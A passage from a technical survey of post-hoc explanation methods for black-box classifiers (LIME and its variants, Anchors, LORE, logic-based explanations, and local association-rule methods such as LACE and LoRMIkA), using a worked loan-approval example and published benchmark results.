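|---|---|---|
| yes, yes | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.9 and 0.9 |
| yes, no | 0.5 and −0.5 | 0.1 and −0.9 |
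| no, yes | −0.5 and 0.5 | −0.9 and 0.1 |
| no, no | −0.5 and −0.5 | −0.1 and −0.1 |

For an applicant with enough income but too much debt, debt is the only obstacle, since the classifier would refuse the loan with or without the income. The coefficients reflect this with the narrow kernel but not with equal weights. Garreau and von Luxburg found the same kind of error when explaining a model that was flat except for one bump. Inputs far from the bump still had a large coefficient for a direction if they were level with the bump in that direction. The last row of the table shows a weakness of narrow kernels. An applicant who fails both conditions gets coefficients close to zero, because no single change would alter the refusal.

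A narrow kernel also wastes most of the sample. A common way to measure this is to divide the square of the summed weights by the sum of the squared weights, which gives the number of equally weighted samples that would be about as informative. At *q* = 0.9, 5,000 artificial loan applicants are about as informative as 690 equally weighted ones. With 14 yes-or-no features instead of four, they would be about as informative as five.

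Wide kernels also cause trouble when there are many features. In *Statistical stability indices for LIME*, Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020) applied LIME to a credit-scoring model with 100 variables. Almost all the variables had small coefficients and appeared equally important. Visani and colleagues attribute this to the kernel, whose weights no longer distinguish near from far because, with so many features, all artificial records lie at nearly the same distance from the original.

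Changing the kernel width can reverse the sign of a feature's coefficient. In Mardaoui and Garreau's tests, the word "came" counted against a prediction at a width of about 0.1 and in favour of it above 0.2. Garreau and von Luxburg found similar sign changes in a model of wine quality and therefore recommend wide kernels, which make the coefficients steadier but less local. Nobody has found a principled way to choose the width.

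### Different results from the same input

LIME draws a new random sample each time, so two runs on the same input give different coefficients. On the loan classifier the differences are small. With 1,000 equally weighted samples, each coefficient has a standard error of about 0.016, so PHONE might get 0.02 instead of 0 but could not be mistaken for INCOME. This variation becomes a problem when many features have effects of about that size and LIME reports only the top few.

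Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, measured how much LIME's explanations vary between runs, using a random forest that classified breast tumours. They explained one patient's prediction 100 times, each time with 1,000 samples and the five features that Lasso selected. Only three features appeared consistently, and even their order varied. Lasso adds to the instability because it tends to select irrelevant features early.

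Their remedy, S-LIME, decides how many samples are enough. Lasso adds features one at a time, always choosing the one that correlates most with what the model has not yet explained. Before each addition, S-LIME tests whether the leading candidate would still beat the runner-up in a new sample. If the test gives a *p*-value of *p* and the required level is α, the sample must grow from *n* to about

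*n*′ = *n* × (Z<sub>α</sub> / Z<sub>*p*</sub>)²,

where Z<sub>α</sub> and Z<sub>*p*</sub> are the values that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α and *p*. With 1,000 samples, a *p*-value of 0.2 and a required level of 0.05, S-LIME would start again with about 3,800. It needs an upper limit, because two features may matter equally. INCOME and LOWDEBT do, so no sample would ever settle which of them comes first.

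Visani and colleagues propose measuring the problem instead, by running LIME several times and computing two indices. One is the average share of selected variables that two runs have in common, so two runs that choose five variables each and agree on three score 60%. The other compares the coefficients of the same variable across runs, using their estimated sampling error. *OptiLIME* (2020) uses both indices to find the most stable explanation that still fits the black box well.

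Stability is desirable, but it is not evidence that an explanation is correct. With unlimited samples and equal weights, every run would produce the same coefficients for the loan applicant, and the linear model would still predict 0.75.

### HF-LIME and ABLE

Some newer methods try to improve the fit. HF-LIME, introduced by Shrestha and colleagues, changes both the sampling and the surrogate. It draws points from a ball around the input, at distances that follow the kernel, which avoids wasting samples on distant points with tiny weights. It then fits a sum of hinge functions to these points. A hinge function such as max(0, *x* − *t*) is zero up to a cut-off *t* and then rises linearly, so the surrogate can bend where the black box's behaviour changes.

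It can also multiply hinges for different features. A single product, INCOME × LOWDEBT, would reproduce the loan classifier exactly and show that the two conditions work together. The sampling is less suited to yes-or-no features, because points in a ball have fractional values, which these features cannot take.

Shrestha and colleagues tested HF-LIME on five datasets, with three kinds of black box and six kernel widths. They measured the root mean square error, which is roughly the typical gap between the surrogate's prediction and the black box's probability. On average, HF-LIME's error was 64.8% lower than LIME's. LEMON, an earlier method that uses the same ball sampling but keeps a linear surrogate, reduced the error by 47%, so most of the gain comes from the choice of samples rather than the hinges. For a neural network on the breast cancer data at the default width, LEMON's error was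 lower than HF-LIME's (0.228 against 0.287).

LIME's error in that case was 0.985. A surrogate that always predicted 0.5 could not have an error above 0.5, so the high error probably reflects the test as well as LIME. The test points came from the same ball sampling that LEMON and HF-LIME use for fitting, which puts LIME at a disadvantage.

Khadka, Lei and colleagues (2025) argue that if an input is far from the boundary between two labels, nearly all samples around it have the same label and contain little information about the boundary. Their method, ABLE (Adversarially Bracketed Local Explanation), starts from 150 points close to the input. It changes each one as little as possible until the label flips, then changes the result until the label flips back. This produces pairs of points just on either side of the boundary, and ABLE fits a logistic regression to them.

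Khadka and colleagues tested four versions of ABLE on 18 neural networks, three for each of six datasets. They measured fit by R², the share of the variation in the black box's output that the surrogate reproduces. (In the loan applicant example with equal weights, LIME's R² is two thirds.) They measured stability by how much the five most important features stayed the same after a small change to the input.

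| Method | Average R² | Average stability | Seconds per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABLE, version with the best fit | 0.906 | 0.915 | 1.4–3.8 |
| ABLE, version that only queries the model | 0.831 | 0.901 | 2.1–4.1 |
| LIME | 0.502 | 0.878 | 0.1–0.2 |
| GLIME (LIME with the kernel built into the sampling) | 0.502 | 0.903 | 0.2 |

Only the second row is a fair comparison for black boxes, because the other three versions of ABLE use the network's gradients, which requires access to its inner workings. The version of ABLE that uses only queries still fits much better than LIME but is no more stable than GLIME.

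The difference in fit is hard to interpret because Khadka and colleagues scored each method on samples from its own neighbourhood. ABLE's neighbourhood was small, and a linear model usually fits a small region more easily. Size probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because ABLE's average R² fell only from 0.908 to 0.890 when they made its radius five times larger. The results also vary by model. On one network for the census data, LIME scored 0.946 and the best version of ABLE scored 0.874, while on one for forest cover types, LIME scored 0.026 and ABLE scored 0.972.

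### Inputs that never occur

Moradi and Samwald object that perturbation can create unrealistic inputs, on which a model may behave differently than on real ones. Half of the artificial loan applicants have either a payslip without a sufficient income or a sufficient income without a payslip, and the lender has never had an applicant like that. Similarly, deleting words from "Where is Mile High Stadium?" can leave "is high".

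Newer methods can have the same problem. One of ABLE's test datasets describes mushrooms using only categories, such as colour and shape. Khadka and colleagues turned the categories into numbers and let ABLE change them in small steps, so it could produce a point between the codes for two colours, which does not describe any possible mushroom.

Only altered inputs can separate the effects of features that always occur together. If LIME drew its samples from the lender's real records, INCOME and PAYSLIP would be identical in every sample. With equal weights, any two coefficients that add up to 0.5 would then fit equally well, and ridge regression would give each feature 0.25. It would give the same result for the second lender, whose classifier reads PAYSLIP and ignores INCOME. When LIME varies the features independently, it creates unrealistic applicants whose INCOME and PAYSLIP values differ.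 The two classifiers disagree only on these applicants, so including them lets LIME give INCOME 0.5 and PAYSLIP 0 for the first lender, and the reverse for the second.

Sarpong and Commey describe two ways to define the value of a known feature. The first averages the model's output over the real records that share the feature. For a classifier that outputs only labels, this average is the confidence that CIE uses. The second averages the output over artificial records that keep the feature fixed and fill in the others without regard to it, as LIME's sampling does. On the loan data, "has a payslip" has a value of 0.5 for "approve" under the first definition and 0.25, the base rate, under the second. The two definitions are guaranteed to agree only if the features are independent. The first measures what a payslip indicates about the decision, while the second measures what the payslip itself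 contributes to it.

Several variants of LIME are designed to make the samples more realistic. MPS-LIME accounts for dependencies between features, CVAE-LIME trains a neural network to generate samples, and CALIME follows causal relationships that it infers from a reference dataset. Visani and colleagues mention a method that uses only real records from the training data, but warn that it may fit badly where such records are scarce. All of these methods bring LIME closer to CIE and share part of its weakness. A generator that has learned that PAYSLIP always equals INCOME will never produce the applicants that distinguish the two lenders.

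How realistic LIME's samples need to be depends on why a combination of values is missing from the data. Someone could well send in a payslip that shows too low an income, so it is useful to know how the classifier would label that person. Other combinations are impossible. For example, the Adult data records education level in two columns, once as a name and once as a number. If LIME varies them independently, it creates people with "some college" in one column and the number for a much lower level in the other. There is no correct label for the classifier to give, because no such person can exist.

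## Anchors and LORE, which find rules by altering the input

Like LIME, Anchors makes altered copies of one input and runs the black box on them to get their labels, but its explanation is a rule instead of a list of weights. The rule consists of a few of the input's feature values. As long as these stay the same, the label should almost never change, even if the other features do. For example, a sentiment classifier labeled "This movie is not bad" as positive, and Ribeiro and colleagues explain this with the rule that the sentence contains both "not" and "bad".

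### What counts as an anchor

A rule *A* is an anchor for an input *x* if *x* satisfies it and its precision is at least a chosen threshold τ. For an arbitrary black box, nobody can compute the precision exactly. Anchors therefore estimates it from samples and requires only that the rule reach the threshold with a probability of at least 1 − δ. Among the rules that qualify, it looks for the one with the widest coverage:

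maximise cov(*A*) subject to P(prec(*A*) ≥ τ) ≥ 1 − δ.

Without the preference for coverage, the task would be trivial, because a rule that fixes every feature always has a precision of 1, even though it applies only to the input itself. Ribeiro and colleagues set τ to 0.95 and δ to 0.05 in their experiments.

For tables, Anchors keeps the values that the rule names and copies the rest from one randomly chosen row of a dataset. For texts, it keeps the rule's words and replaces others with random words of the same part of speech, preferring those with similar meanings. The altered sentences are as long as the original and usually more natural than the fragments LIME creates by deleting words.

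### How the search spends its queries

The search starts from an empty rule, which every input satisfies. In each round, it adds one more of the input's feature values to each rule it has kept, estimates the precision of the new rules and keeps the best ten. Unlike CIE, it sets no minimum precision for these unfinished rules, so it can keep a condition that is weak alone and later combine it with another.

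Estimating every rule's precision equally well would waste queries on hopeless candidates. Anchors treats the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler looking for the best of several slot machines. Each candidate rule is a machine. A pull means drawing one perturbed input that satisfies the rule and querying the black box, with a reward of 1 if the label stays the same. To find the single best rule, the algorithm keeps a lower and an upper bound on each candidate's precision and proceeds as follows:

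1. Take the rule with the highest estimated precision as the leader.
2. Among the others, take the rule with the highest upper bound as its rival.
3. Draw one more sample for each of the two and update their bounds.
4. Stop when the rival's upper bound is no more than a tolerance ε above the leader's lower bound.

The leader's precision is then within ε of the best candidate's with probability at least 1 − δ. Ribeiro and colleagues set ε to 0.1. Keeping the best ten rules works much the same way.

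The best rules must still pass the precision threshold, τ. If τ lies between a rule's two bounds, Anchors keeps sampling until both bounds are on the same side of it. Rules with a precision closer to τ need more samples. If τ is 0.95, about 60 samples without a label change are enough to accept a perfect rule, because a rule with a precision of 0.95 has less than a 5% chance of keeping the label 59 times in a row. By a similar calculation, a rule with a precision of 0.96 needs about 2,700 samples. The real numbers are somewhat higher because Anchors checks its bounds repeatedly. Ribeiro and colleagues report that an explanation took between a few seconds and a few minutes.

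Adding a condition to a rule can never increase its coverage, so once Anchors has found an anchor, it drops every candidate that does not cover more than that anchor. It stops when no candidates are left.

### Why an anchor is not a surrogate model

Anchors is often grouped with LIME, partly because an earlier version was called aLIME, or "anchor LIME". Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) presented that version in *Nothing Else Matters*, where they called the original LIME "linear LIME". aLIME looked for the shortest rule that was precise enough, since short rules tend to cover more cases. Guidotti and colleagues also describe Anchors as an extension of LIME.

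LIME and Anchors both perturb the input, but only LIME fits a surrogate model, which gives a value for any input. An anchor gives a label only to inputs that satisfy it. For example, a rule that requires the words "not" and "bad" gives no label, negative or otherwise, to a sentence that lacks either word. Fidelity over a whole set of inputs is therefore undefined for a single anchor. The closest equivalents are its coverage and precision.

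### An anchor for the loan applicant

Suppose we apply Anchors to the applicant with "yes" on all four features, and it copies values from the lender's 1,000 records. The table compares the precision of several rules with their confidence for "approve" in those records.

| Rule | Confidence | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| INCOME | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| LOWDEBT | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
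| PAYSLIP | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| PHONE | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| INCOME and LOWDEBT | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| PAYSLIP and LOWDEBT | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

After the first round, INCOME and LOWDEBT are the leading candidates. In the second, their combination has a precision of 1 and becomes the anchor. Every rule with three conditions covers at most a quarter of the applicants, so the search ends.

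PAYSLIP with LOWDEBT fails because Anchors fixes only those two values and takes INCOME from another row. Half the time INCOME is "no" there, and the classifier refuses the applicant. For the second lender, whose classifier uses PAYSLIP instead of INCOME, Anchors would return PAYSLIP and LOWDEBT. Anchors can therefore distinguish the two lenders, like LIME and unlike CIE.

Anchors succeeds here only because it overwrites values in other applicants' rows. If it picked only real applicants who satisfy the rule, as the formula for precision might suggest, precision would equal confidence.

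### One threshold or a total over many rules

Anchors tests one rule at a time, so it can't count the same evidence twice, as CIE can when it adds up the scores of many itemsets. Adding EMAIL to the data changed CIE's label, but the precision of INCOME with LOWDEBT would stay at 1. Users can also apply an anchor to other people, whereas CIE's totals of 5.0 and 4.75 describe only this applicant.

The drawback is that Anchors shows the user only one sufficient reason. An applicant whose income is insufficient and whose debt is not low has two anchors with equal coverage, INCOME = no and LOWDEBT = no, but Anchors returns only one. If it returns the income anchor, the applicant might find a better-paid job and be refused again because of the debt.

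A precision threshold has the same weakness as a confidence threshold when a label is common. If a classifier refused 96% of the perturbed applicants, PHONE alone would have a precision of 0.96 for "refuse" and pass as an anchor, even if the classifier never used PHONE. This could not happen in Ribeiro and colleagues' tests on tabular data, because they trained their models on balanced versions of the datasets.

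### LORE and its counterfactual rules

LORE (Local Rule-based Explanations), by Guidotti and colleagues, also tells the user what would change the label. Unlike Anchors, it fits a surrogate, a decision tree trained on artificial neighbours of the input. Since random neighbours may nearly all have the same label, LORE creates two groups of equal size, one with the input's label and one with the other.

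A genetic algorithm produces each group. It starts with identical copies of the input and changes them over ten generations. In each generation, it selects the fittest candidates, swaps feature values between some of them, and replaces other values with random ones that follow the feature's distribution in the data. For the group with the same label, the fitness of a candidate *z* is

fitness(*z*) = 1<sub>*b*(*z*) = *b*(*x*)</sub> + (1 − *d*(*x*, *z*)) − 1<sub>*z* = *x*</sub>,

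where *b* is the black box and *d* is a distance between 0 and 1. For the other group, the first term rewards a different label instead. The fittest candidates are as similar as possible to the input without being copies of it.

LORE then fits the tree to both groups. The input's path through the tree becomes the factual rule. The paths to the other label are possible counterfactual rules, and LORE keeps the ones where the input fails the fewest conditions. In one of Guidotti and colleagues' examples, a lender refuses a 22-year-old clerk with an income of 800. The factual rule is that the lender refuses clerks aged 25 or younger with an income of at most 900. Four paths lead to approval. LORE returns the two that need only one change, either an income above 900 or a different kind of job, because the other two need two changes.

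Unlike Anchors and CIE, LORE does not need the user to divide numeric features into ranges, because its decision tree sets the cut-offs. If there are enough neighbours on both sides of a €2,500 income limit, the tree can split close to that limit.

For the approved loan applicant, a tree that splits on INCOME and LOWDEBT gives the same factual rule as Anchors. It also shows that failing either condition would lead to refusal. For the applicant who fails both conditions, the counterfactual rule requires both to change, which the anchor did not show.

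However, a neighbourhood can be too close to the input. Suppose LORE kept only the fittest neighbours of the approved applicant, which each differ from the applicant in one feature. The approved ones would lack a payslip or a phone number, and the refused ones would lack a sufficient income or have too much debt. A tree could separate the two groups perfectly by approving anyone missing either a payslip or a phone number and refusing everyone else, including the original applicant, who has both. In practice, the random changes leave some neighbours that differ in several features, which usually favours the correct tree.

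Guidotti and colleagues tested LORE on three datasets with three types of black box. The tree gave the input the same label as the black box in 96% of cases, but the counterfactual rules were much less reliable. When the researchers changed each input just enough to satisfy a counterfactual rule, the black box gave it the label the rule predicted in only 59% of cases. This figure was 49% when neighbours from the dataset and additional random ones replaced those from the genetic algorithm. The genetic algorithm therefore helps, but people could still follow LORE's advice and get the same decision.

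A later version, LORE<sub>sa</sub> ("stable and actionable"), addresses several of these problems. It generates five neighbourhoods by default, fits a tree to each and merges the trees into one, which makes the rules vary less between runs. If the merged tree gives the input the wrong label, the process starts again. LORE<sub>sa</sub> also checks counterfactual examples with the black box before showing them. An explanation takes about five minutes on average.

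Users of LORE<sub>sa</sub> can also exclude changes that are impossible for the person. One example for the original LORE, based on a dataset of criminal defendants, includes a counterfactual rule that changes the defendant's race. Such a rule is useless as advice to the defendant but could be important to someone checking the system for discrimination.

### Long rules near a decision boundary

An anchor can become very long when an input is close to the boundary between two labels. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a married blue-collar worker in the Adult data whom a model placed in the higher-income group with a probability of only 0.57. The anchor needs nine of the person's twelve feature values, so it applies to very few other people. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that LIME may be more useful in such cases, although its users may still apply the weights to the wrong people.

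Rules can also be narrow for inputs away from a decision boundary. If a classifier requires five independent conditions for approval, and half the applicants meet each one, an anchor for an approval must contain all five and covers about 3% of applicants. An anchor for a refusal needs only one failed condition and covers half the applicants.

On real data, an anchor covered on average 8–11% of the test records in Adult, 17–29% in the Lending Club data, and 1–7% in a dataset of former prisoners, depending on the model. A few carefully chosen anchors can together cover much more. In their 2016 paper, Ribeiro and colleagues found two that covered 65% of Adult.

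### What the altered inputs leave out

A rule's precision is measured on inputs altered in a particular way, so altering them differently can produce a different rule. One of Ribeiro and colleagues' models answers questions about pictures. When asked what animal is featured in a picture, it correctly answers "dog", and the anchor is the word "What". The altered questions behind this rule include one about a toenail in a flowchart, to which the model also answers "dog". The rule exposes a real flaw, but it does not show how often the model would be wrong about questions people actually ask.

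For images, Anchors keeps some patches of the original and covers the rest with another picture. Ribeiro and colleagues call the resulting images "quite unrealistic" and warn against using these perturbations to compare explanations of different images.

A threshold below 1 also hides rare exceptions. Suppose the lender's classifier also refused the 1% of applicants on a fraud list. INCOME with LOWDEBT would still have a precision of 0.99 and meet the threshold, so the explanation would omit the list.

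### Rules without exceptions

*Computing Rule-Based Explanations by Leveraging Counterfactuals* (Geng, Schleich and Suciu, 2022) therefore uses a stricter standard called global consistency, which requires every possible input that satisfies a rule to receive the same label, even if the input doesn't occur in the data. About 87% of the rules from Anchors failed this test, apparently on the Adult data. MinSetCover, which only requires a rule to hold for all recorded cases, had a failure rate of 97.4% on Adult.

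These failures are consistent with the Anchors guarantee, which allows up to 5% of the perturbed inputs to change label. Some of the exceptions may also describe people who could not exist, because the test covers every combination of feature values. But even one real exception can undermine a rule meant to show that a decision was fair. Geng and colleagues imagine a life insurer whose rule is to refuse everyone who smokes and has high blood pressure. This rule can reassure a refused customer, but not if a friend who also meets both conditions has been accepted.

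Geng and colleagues also tested whether Anchors could recover a known rule. They built artificial classifiers that each consisted of a single rule. When that rule had six conditions, only 7.8% of the explanations from Anchors included all six. On real classifiers, the rules from Anchors usually contained three or four redundant conditions.

The bandit's tolerance may be one cause of the redundancy. In the example with five required conditions, a rule with one of them has a precision of about 0.06, and a rule with one irrelevant condition has about 0.03. The gap is smaller than the tolerance of 0.1, so the bandit can stop before identifying the better rule. The search then adds conditions to the rules it has kept and never removes any.

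Redundant conditions matter when a rule is used as evidence of discrimination. For a model that predicts whether former prisoners will be rearrested, one anchor includes being male and being black. Ribeiro and colleagues conclude from anchors like this that the model would be unfair in bail decisions. Supporting that conclusion would require removing race from the rule and checking that the precision falls.

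Testing every possible input quickly becomes infeasible. If each of *n* features has *N* values and a rule fixes *k* of them, the number of inputs to check is

*N*<sup>*n*−*k*</sup>.

For INCOME and LOWDEBT, the number is only four. For a rule that fixes 10 of the 34 features in a Yelp dataset, it is *N*<sup>24</sup>, which exceeds 16 million even if each feature has only two possible values.

Geng and colleagues take a shortcut by searching for counterfactuals, which are altered inputs that receive the other label. If a rule has no exceptions, every counterfactual must change at least one of the rule's features. Their algorithm holds the rule's features fixed, looks for a counterfactual that changes only other features, and adds those changed features to the rule. For the loan applicant, it might first find that changing INCOME leads to refusal and add INCOME to the rule. With INCOME fixed,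 it finds that changing LOWDEBT also leads to refusal and adds LOWDEBT. With both fixed, no counterfactual exists, so the rule is complete without PAYSLIP.

The guarantee depends on the search for counterfactuals, which can miss some. Even with the more thorough version of the algorithm, 1% of the rules for FICO and 23% of the rules for Yelp, two harder datasets, had exceptions.

### Logic-based explanations

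A method that doesn't try every input has to examine the model itself to be certain that a rule has no exceptions. Logic-based methods translate the model into formulas and use a solver, a program that determines whether a set of formulas can all be true at once. They produce abductive explanations. Each is a set of feature values that guarantees the label, and removing any value from the set would lose the guarantee.

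*Beyond Explaining Predictions* (Chagas, Cavalcante and Rocha, 2026) describes how this works for boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many decision trees. Each path through a tree becomes an if-then formula. The algorithm starts with all the input's feature values and tries to remove them one at a time. After each removal, the solver looks for an input that matches the remaining values but gets the other label. If it finds one, the algorithm puts the value back. Otherwise, the value stays out.

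For the loan applicant, removing INCOME or LOWDEBT makes a refusal possible, so both values stay. PAYSLIP and PHONE can be removed. The result is the same as the anchor, but it is proved rather than estimated.

The explanation is not always the shortest possible. Suppose a classifier approves applicants who meet either condition A or both B and C, and an applicant meets all three. Removing A first leaves B and C, although A alone would be enough.

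The main drawback is that these methods need access to the model's inner workings, so they can't explain a true black box. They also need a formula for every path in every tree and a separate solver call for each feature. The explanations can be long. In Chagas and colleagues' tests on Adult, they used an average of 7.4 of the 14 features for one label and 4.9 for the other. For a dataset of spam emails, the averages were about 12 and 13 out of 57. The explanations also give exact values, such as an age of 40 and a working week of 46 hours, so few other people match them.

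Some of this length comes from ruling out inputs that never occur. If the lender's classifier required INCOME, PAYSLIP and LOWDEBT, a strict explanation would need all three, even though INCOME and PAYSLIP always have the same value among real applicants.

Chagas and colleagues also show that the model's probability for a guaranteed label can be low for some inputs that match the explanation. It might be 0.98 for the original input but only 0.51 for another. They therefore calculate the lowest probability that the model assigns to the label across all matching inputs. They call this a guarantee of confidence, but it refers to the model's own probability, not the share of records that CIE counts.

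Users can demand a higher guaranteed probability, and the algorithm then keeps any feature value whose removal would let the probability fall below that level. For one person in the Adult data, the original explanation had five features and guaranteed a probability of 0.51, while a new one with six features guaranteed 0.89. The table shows averages for one of the two labels in each dataset. The stricter version requires every matching input to have at least 75% of the original input's score, which is the model's output before conversion to a probability.

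| Dataset | Probability for the original input | Guaranteed by the ordinary explanation | Guaranteed by the stricter explanation | Number of features, ordinary and stricter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.84 | 4.9 and 6.7 |
| Spam emails | 0.92 | 0.52 | 0.89 | 13.3 and 19.1 |

The algorithm found an explanation with a higher guarantee but the same number of features for 1–34% of the inputs, depending on the dataset and label.

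### Rules for language models that retrieve documents

Rorseth, Godfrey and colleagues (2025), in *Rule-Based Explanations for Retrieval-Augmented LLM Systems*, apply strict rules to a black-box system. In retrieval-augmented generation, a program searches for documents relevant to a question and gives them to a language model along with the question. Each document is an item. A rule might be that whenever the model receives documents 2 and 4, its answer contradicts the medical evidence. The user defines which property of the answers to look for, and a second language model can check each answer for it.

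These rules have no support because there are no existing records in which to count them. Rorseth and colleagues instead create each combination of the retrieved documents once. They require 100% confidence, so a rule for document 2 is valid only if the answer has the property in every combination that includes document 2.

Unlike CIE's subset condition, this requirement lets the search discard candidates early without losing any valid rule. The search starts with all the documents and removes them step by step. If a combination fails, the search can skip every smaller set inside it, because a rule built on a smaller set would also have to hold for the failed combination.

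In a case study about treatments for long COVID, the system retrieved five documents, and the shortest valid rule contained documents 2 and 4. Neither document was enough alone, so CIE's subset condition could easily miss such a pair, as it missed INCOME with LOWDEBT.

The number of combinations doubles with each additional document, reaching 1,024 with ten. Rorseth and colleagues tested their method on 50 questions that each required information from two documents. With ten documents, the search needed about 500 queries to find all the rules about including documents and about 250 to find the rules about leaving them out. They estimate that this takes a few minutes and consider ten documents a practical limit, unless users group documents first.

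Rules about leaving out documents held less often than expected, partly because the model could sometimes answer correctly without the documents it was supposed to need. Each rule applies only to one question and the documents retrieved for it. Because language models often generate text partly at random, a rule that holds for every combination of documents in one run may fail in the next.

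## Association rules learned around one input

CIE mines its itemsets from a whole dataset, so each itemset has one score for all inputs. Several other methods also mine association rules from a black box's labels, but only from records close to the input they explain, so an itemset's score can differ between neighbourhoods. In the heart disease example, stress would have different scores for women and men if each neighbourhood contained mostly people of one sex.

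Few datasets have many records close to any one input, so these methods must find or create them. They also differ in how they choose and score rules.

### Nearby real records

LACE (Local Agnostic attribute Contribution Explanation) finds its rules in real records. Pastor (2021), in *Pattern-based algorithms for Explainable AI*, describes four steps:

1. Find the *K* training records nearest to the input and ask the black box for their labels.
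2. Train an associative classifier called L3 on these records. By default, its rules need a support of at least 1% and a confidence of at least 50%.
3. Keep the rules that match the input.
4. Measure how much the black box's probability for the label changes when it has to do without the features in a rule.

Most classifiers can't process a record with missing features. LACE therefore replaces the omitted values with values from the data, chosen without regard to the features that stay, and averages the black box's outputs. For a set of features *S*, the prediction difference is

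δ<sub>*S*</sub> = *f*(*x*) − E[*f*(*x* with the features in *S* replaced)],

where *f* is the probability of the label. LACE computes this difference for each single feature, for the features in each matching rule, and for the features in all the matching rules together. An input with 14 features has 16,383 possible sets of features to omit, but if three rules match, LACE tests only 18.

Pastor illustrates the method with Monk-1, an artificial dataset with six features, *a* to *f*. A record belongs to class 1 if *a* = *b* or if *e* = 1. One record has *a* = 3, *b* = 3 and *e* = 1, so it meets both conditions, and a neural network correctly puts it in class 1. LACE finds a separate rule for each condition, one with *a* = 3 and *b* = 3 and the other with *e* = 1, whereas Anchors would return only one of them.

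Omitting *a* and *b* hardly changes the network's probability, because *e* = 1 is enough for class 1. Omitting *e* also has little effect, because *a* still equals *b*. When LACE omits all three, the probability drops sharply. It would fall from 1 to 0.5 for a classifier that had learned the rule exactly, since half of all possible records are in class 1. A method that omitted only one feature at a time would find almost no effect on the probability.

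A naive Bayes classifier also puts this record in class 1, but LACE finds only the rule with *e* = 1. This correctly describes the classifier, which treats the features as independent and so can't learn that *a* has to equal *b*. Pastor (2018), in *Deriving Local Internal Logic for Black Box Models*, had found the same contrast for a similar record.

Single features matter more when a label depends on several conditions at once. *Enhancing Interpretability of Black Box Models by means of Local Rules* (Pastor and Baralis, 2019) explains a record with *a* = 1, *b* = 2 and *e* = 3, which a neural network puts in class 0. Class 0 requires that *a* differs from *b* and that *e* is not 1. LACE identifies the three features as one set. For an exact classifier, omitting *a* alone would lower the probability of class 0 by a third, and omitting *e* alone would lower it by a quarter.

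LACE chooses *K* automatically. For large datasets, it starts with the square root of the number of records and increases *K* by that amount at each step. It normally stops when omitting the features in the rules has nearly the same effect as omitting every feature (within 0.02 by default). This test can detect when the rules leave out something important, but not when they include something irrelevant.

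Like Moradi and Samwald, Pastor prefers real records because altered ones may be unrealistic. But the nearest real records can be uninformative. In the loan data, 125 applicants have "yes" on all four features. LACE would start with about 32 neighbours, all identical to the applicant and all approved. Every itemset, including PHONE, would then have a confidence of 1 for "approve". LACE would need more than 125 neighbours to include a refusal.

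Suppose the neighbourhood has grown enough to include refused applicants and approved ones without a phone number. The best rule for "approve" then contains INCOME, PAYSLIP and LOWDEBT. L3 prefers it to INCOME with LOWDEBT because it chooses the longer of two rules with equal support and confidence. The rule therefore includes the irrelevant payslip, but the prediction differences reveal the mistake:

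| Omitted features | Average output for "approve" | Prediction difference |
|---|---|---|
| INCOME | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| LOWDEBT | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| PAYSLIP | 1.00 | 0 |
| PHONE | 1.00 | 0 |
| INCOME, PAYSLIP and LOWDEBT | 0.25 | 0.75 |

LACE succeeds here because replacing INCOME alone creates applicants who have a payslip but not sufficient income. Its scores therefore depend on the kind of unrealistic record it avoids when searching for rules.

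### New records that follow the data

PALEX (Pattern Aided Local Explanation) creates artificial records near the input, guided by frequent patterns in the training data. It then looks for contrast patterns, which are itemsets much more common with one label than with the others, like the emerging patterns in CAEP. Because it can return several patterns, it suits predictions that have more than one explanation. In *Explaining Decisions of Black-box Models using BARBE*, Motallebi, Anik and Zaïane object that PALEX requires users to set a minimum support and a minimum growth rate, and needs probabilities from the black box. They also criticise LACE for needing the training data, which may be unavailable or sparse near the input. Pastor accepts that LACE would have to use artificial neighbours if there were no training data.

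LoRMIkA (Local Rule-based Model Interpretability with k-optimal Associations) combines real and artificial records. Rajapaksha, Bergmeir and Buntine (2019), in *LoRMIkA*, start with at least 40 of the nearest training records for each label, so the neighbourhood always contains both outcomes. They create half of the new records by choosing a point between two neighbours *x* and *y*:

*x* + α(*y* − *x*), with α between 0 and 1.

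For the other half, they add part of the difference between two neighbours to a third:

*x* + σ(*y* − *z*), with σ between 0.5 and 1.

These formulas apply to numerical features. For categorical features, LoRMIkA copies the values of the most similar of these neighbours to the input. The black box then labels all the records, old and new.

A search algorithm called OPUS finds the *k* best rules by a measure that the user selects: confidence, lift, support, coverage or leverage. Coverage here means the support of the rule's conditions. Leverage is the difference between how often the conditions and the label occur together and how often they would do so if they were independent:

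leverage = P(conditions and label) − P(conditions) × P(label).

OPUS doesn't require a minimum support, so it can find rare associations. It guards against coincidences with Fisher's exact test and a small-count adjustment similar to the base-rate correction described earlier.

### Predictive rules and informative rules

Rajapaksha and colleagues argue that the most predictive rule is not necessarily the best explanation. When two rules cover the same records, a classifier needs only one, but a user may want to see both. A rule can also have high confidence by coincidence. They therefore distinguish predictive rules, which have high confidence, from interesting ones, which have high lift or leverage.

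Their main example is a 27-year-old defendant with four prior offences, from the COMPAS data on criminal reoffending. A random forest gives him a 65% probability of being at high risk. LoRMIkA returns four kinds of rule, depending on whether the rule's conditions are true of him and whether its label is the one he received:

| Conditions | Label | True of the defendant? | Confidence | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
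| Aged 26 to 29 and a violent reoffender | High | Yes | 0.93 | 1.22 |
| Fewer than 5 prior offences | Medium or low | Yes | 0.546 | 2.31 |
| More than 6 prior offences | High | No | 0.98 | 1.29 |
| Over 29 and fewer than 4 prior offences | Medium or low | No | 0.87 | 3.7 |

The first two rows support the argument. Dividing confidence by lift shows that about 76% of the neighbourhood has the label "high" and 24% has "medium or low". Having fewer than five prior offences more than doubles the probability of the rarer label, while the rule about age and violence raises the probability of "high" only from 0.76 to 0.93. Leverage ranks the two rules in the same order, with about 0.10 for the rule on prior offences and 0.04 for the other. A search for the most confident rules would miss the main fact in the defendant's favour. But sorting by lift favours rules for the rarer label, because their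 highest possible lift is about 4.2, compared with only 1.3 for "high".

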